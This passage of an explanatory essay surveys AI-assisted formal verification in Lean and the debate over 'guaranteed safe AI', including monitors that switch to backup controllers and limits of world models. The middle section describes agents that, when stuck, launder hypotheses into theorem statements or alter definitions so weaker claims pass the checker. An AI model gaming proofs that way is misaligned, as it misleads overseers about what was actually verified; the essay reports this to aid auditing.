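The mathematics is considerably harder than MLCert's counting of possible networks. For a class with infinitely many models, the theory instead counts how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover the whole class. Call this number N(ε). Dudley's theorem, one of the main results in the library, uses it to bound the largest of a family of random quantities X_t:

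$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_t X_t\Big]\ \le\ 12\sqrt2\,\sigma\int_0^D\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\;d\varepsilon.$$

Here D is the diameter of the class, and σ limits how much X_t can differ between models that are close together. In learning theory, X_t can be the amount by which model t looks better on the training data than it really is, due to chance. The proof approximates each model by one from a coarse list, then by one from a list twice as fine, and so on, and adds up the differences between successive approximations.

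The project produced about 60 lines an hour. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 200,000 lines, or 5 to 6 lines an hour at 1,800 working hours a year. The comparison is rough because the subjects and proof assistants differ and a longer proof isn't a better one, but it suggests that AI assistance saves a great deal of labour.

The agent needed a lot of guidance. It proved about 15% of the results alone and about 30% from a proof sketch. For another 40% it needed a full proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the remaining 15% needed a person to intervene. Without pointers to relevant lemmas, its first attempts failed about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reduced the failure rate to about 15% by giving it the exact statement, the relevant lemmas, a detailed plan and rules. They say the newest models may not need the pointers.

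They found that the bottleneck was rarely the Lean code and more often the need to spell out an argument that a textbook compresses into a sentence. In one case they told the agent to use "a Fatou-type argument" in a proof involving t log t. Fatou's lemma compares the integral of a limit with the limit of the integrals, but Mathlib's version applies only to functions that are never negative, and t log t is negative between 0 and 1. The agent failed with three successive sets of instructions. It succeeded at once with the fourth, which explained how to make the function nonnegative first by shifting it upwards (adding 1/e is enough).

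The work also exposed gaps in textbooks. Standard statements of Dudley's theorem tend to omit the condition that certain averages exist, or leave the constant unspecified. Some books skip the argument that extends a result from very smooth functions to the general case. Zhang and colleagues describe missing conditions and steps, not false theorems, much like the missing point in the usual proof about decision stumps.

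### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Three of the statements that Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to prove were false. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that isn't monotone. If a curve only falls, a rectangle as high as its left end covers the area under it. For x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, that rectangle has height 0, but the area is 1/6. The agent reviewed its work several times without recognising that the statements were false, and proposed ever larger changes to the proofs. People found the problem by constructing counterexamples.

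Zhang and colleagues describe these cases as successful proofs of false statements, but they also say the agent kept reporting a gap in each proof. Lean would not have accepted a complete proof of a false statement, so these mistakes wasted time but could not have put a false theorem into the library. A greater danger is a statement that is true and provable but weaker than the one people wanted.

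An agent can produce such a statement by adding an assumption. If it gets stuck proving that the average of many measurements is approximately normally distributed, it can add that claim as a hypothesis. Lean will accept the proof because the new theorem is true. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this hypothesis laundering. An agent can also hide the assumption in a definition, for example by defining a "regular" measurement as one whose average is approximately normal. The theorem about regular measurements then looks unchanged. The paper calls this definition drift. It is harder to notice because statistical definitions build on one another, and one altered definition can affect every theorem that depends on it.

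Wei and colleagues met this problem while formalising the theory of how estimates behave as samples grow. A manager agent coordinates seven kinds of specialist agent, which plan, search Mathlib, write proofs, review them and merge the results. One specialist, the Auditor, searches a standard textbook, Aad van der Vaart's *Asymptotic Statistics*, for the source of each hypothesis of a main theorem and each part of a project definition, and records the passage and page. The agents may keep an assumption if the book states or implies it, or if Lean needs it to express the same idea. Otherwise they have to remove it or refer it for a decision. The Auditor checks the first draft of each theorem and checks again whenever the main statement or an audited definition changes.

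People also audited the resulting library, which includes five major theorems. This was necessary because Lean cannot compare a formal statement with a sentence in a book. The sentence can also be ambiguous. For instance, "converges" might mean that the values converge in every case, that they do so with probability 1, or only that large deviations become unlikely.

A paper can also include an assumption of this kind openly. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, analyse AI coding agents that repeatedly revise their own work. They compare this to boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers by a weighted vote. The appendix that indexes their Lean proofs begins by calling every result machine-checked. One of the results is a bound on errors in new cases:

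$$\Pr[\text{wrong}]\ \le\ \Pr_{\text{train}}[\text{margin}\le\theta]+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1N\left(\frac{d\,\ln^2(N/d)}{\theta^2}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}\right).$$

The margin measures how clearly the vote favours the right answer, N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the weak classifiers. The Lean theorem assumes a known bound of this form, by Robert Schapire and colleagues, as a hypothesis, so it leaves all of the statistics unproved. The Lean code still contains no added axioms or gaps, because a hypothesis is part of a theorem's statement and not an axiom.

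Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues disclose this in the same appendix, and their main conclusions don't use the bound. They add that the bound might not apply to real coding agents, since nobody knows d for a language model and the tasks may not be i.i.d. Their other proofs were more useful. They had conjectured that choosing the best answer from several agents could achieve more than the best single agent, and formalising this conjecture produced a counterexample. Still, a reader who saw only "machine-checked" and "no axioms" would overestimate what they had proved about generalisation.

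They made the assumption to avoid building a library of learning theory. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* reports that in August 2026 Mathlib still had no theory of VC dimension and no Bernstein-type inequality, a sharper relative of Hoeffding's. The paper's Lean development, about 4,500 lines long, also assumes some published results. However, it fully proves a new theorem about how well certain learners compare with a fixed rule, and it proves that the assumed results combine as the paper says. The paper's other main theorem, about what no learner can achieve, relies on one assumed combinatorial result, and a Lean-verified example removes that assumption in the smallest case.

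AI-written proofs reduce the work of proving far more than the work of deciding what to prove. Deciding what to prove can still be a much smaller task than proving it. For the code behind Signal, the specifications and the processor model were 0.4% as long as the proofs, but an error in them could make the proofs worthless.

### The physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that engineers can verify software but denies that this will produce strong guarantees about the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out faults in the lander's software, but they did not prove anything about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software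 would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

The threats that worry AI safety researchers are harder to model than a landing. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body. A map of one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need over a million petabytes. For misinformation, it isn't even clear what to simulate, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will see an answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

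Dickson's main target, besides Tegmark and Omohundro, is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines this approach by three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks that the AI system meets the specification according to the model. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), sets out a similar aim. It predicts that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. This is a forecast about future science, so the remaining work is not yet only engineering.

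*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. The model must allow for everything that can really happen, but it may also allow for things that can't. Fulton and Platzer's cruise control used this idea by allowing for the weaker of two possible brakes. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, since it can work with ranges.

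People who make this reply also argue that there are useful guarantees between certainty and mere estimates. One can prove that the probability of a failure is below some limit, even if one can't prove it is zero. For instance, a limit of one in a million per hour implies at most 0.9% per year. One can also prove safety for a short period and then check again. In one design, an advanced controller runs only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety, so the proof has to cover only the next few steps. A monitor switches to the backup if the observations depart from the model.

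These methods suit machines with few relevant quantities and well-understood physics, but they don't solve the problem of the virus. A model that allows for every effect an unfamiliar sequence might have must allow for serious illness, so the machine would have to refuse nearly every new sequence. A comment on Dickson's essay objects that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That goal is much more practical, because an engineer could prove that a machine rejects every order containing a 50-letter stretch from a list of dangerous sequences. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass, so this proves a different and weaker claim than "the DNA is safe".

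Dickson's argument is therefore strong against guarantees about unrestricted effects on people, but weaker against guarantees about a car's brakes or a machine's list of forbidden orders. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach only as deserving serious investment, not as certain to succeed or to address every risk from AI. Its examples of current or near-future uses come from aircraft, railways and self-driving vehicles.

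### Size, cost and competition

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but disputes some of the larger claims made for it. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a related tool, Hypothesis, a widely used Python library that searches for inputs on which a program violates a stated property.

One objection is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far too many for verification tools, and that proofs which treat those weights as real numbers don't apply to the program that runs, which rounds its numbers. Both points have merit. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had only 138 million parameters. But Murray showed how to include rounding error in a proof, and the bounds by Zhu and colleagues cover language models with billions of parameters because they don't require analysing individual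 weights. Such bounds can't rule out a rare catastrophic failure. Ruling one out would require reasoning about the weights or putting a safeguard around the model.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that it might be better to ask directly what could go wrong and why. The defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Bak and Tran's study of ACAS Xu illustrates both sides. It lists its assumptions, so anyone can dispute them, but the list doesn't mention a third aircraft.

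Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified code, whether written by people or AI, will match the neural networks it is meant to replace at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, companies will keep using networks for those tasks, and the risks will remain. Restricting AI to tools that answer questions wouldn't help for long either, because someone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out each answer automatically.

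How much verification reduces performance depends on what is proved. Proofs about a training program or a sampler don't affect its performance when it runs, while monitors may block useful actions. Proofs about what a trained network computes have so far reduced performance the most, because training image classifiers to be provably robust lowers their accuracy considerably. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for many systems. That reduces the effort of verifying each system but doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

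AI assistance doesn't remove this obstacle, because it makes verified code easier to write only if someone knows an algorithm for the task. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extracting the algorithm from a trained network, but researchers have so far fully explained only tiny networks.

### When the property is false or nobody can state it

A trained model may lack the property that people want to prove, as many of the aircraft networks did. Better libraries and faster proof search would only have revealed this sooner.

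When the seL4 team found a bug, they could correct the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. Engineers can instead add the counterexample to the training data and retrain the network, but this changes many weights at once and may break another property that previously held.

The usual reply is that engineers can design systems for verification from the start, as the seL4 team did with its microkernel. For a learned system, they can train it to be easy to verify, choose a network with a simple structure, or add a formally verified monitor, rather than try to verify whatever training happens to produce.

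Design for verification assumes that a system with the required property can still do its job, and that someone can find such a system. The theorem by Hwang and colleagues about easily verified networks, for example, doesn't show how to train one. A monitor needs a fallback that is safe in every situation. A car can often brake, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Finding such networks and fallbacks is a problem of learning and control, and a proof assistant can confirm a solution without helping to find it.

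Writing the specification is a further difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro want developers to be able to require that an AI system never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. They acknowledge that such requirements are hard to formalise and propose starting with easier ones, such as the requirement that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a system can meet that requirement and still be insecure. As an example of poor security, they mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. During those years, an engineer could have correctly proved that the lock opened only for the right code, but the proof would not have shown that the code was hard to guess.

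Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to specify correct behaviour face limits that are "theoretically fundamental, and not merely practical". He bases part of this argument on a proof that even simplified forms of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. That result alone doesn't refute the engineering argument, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and tools often succeed at it. The lack of a specification is more serious, because a verifier can't start without one. For example, AI systems can propose formal definitions of lying, but people would still have to decide whether any of them captures what they mean by it.
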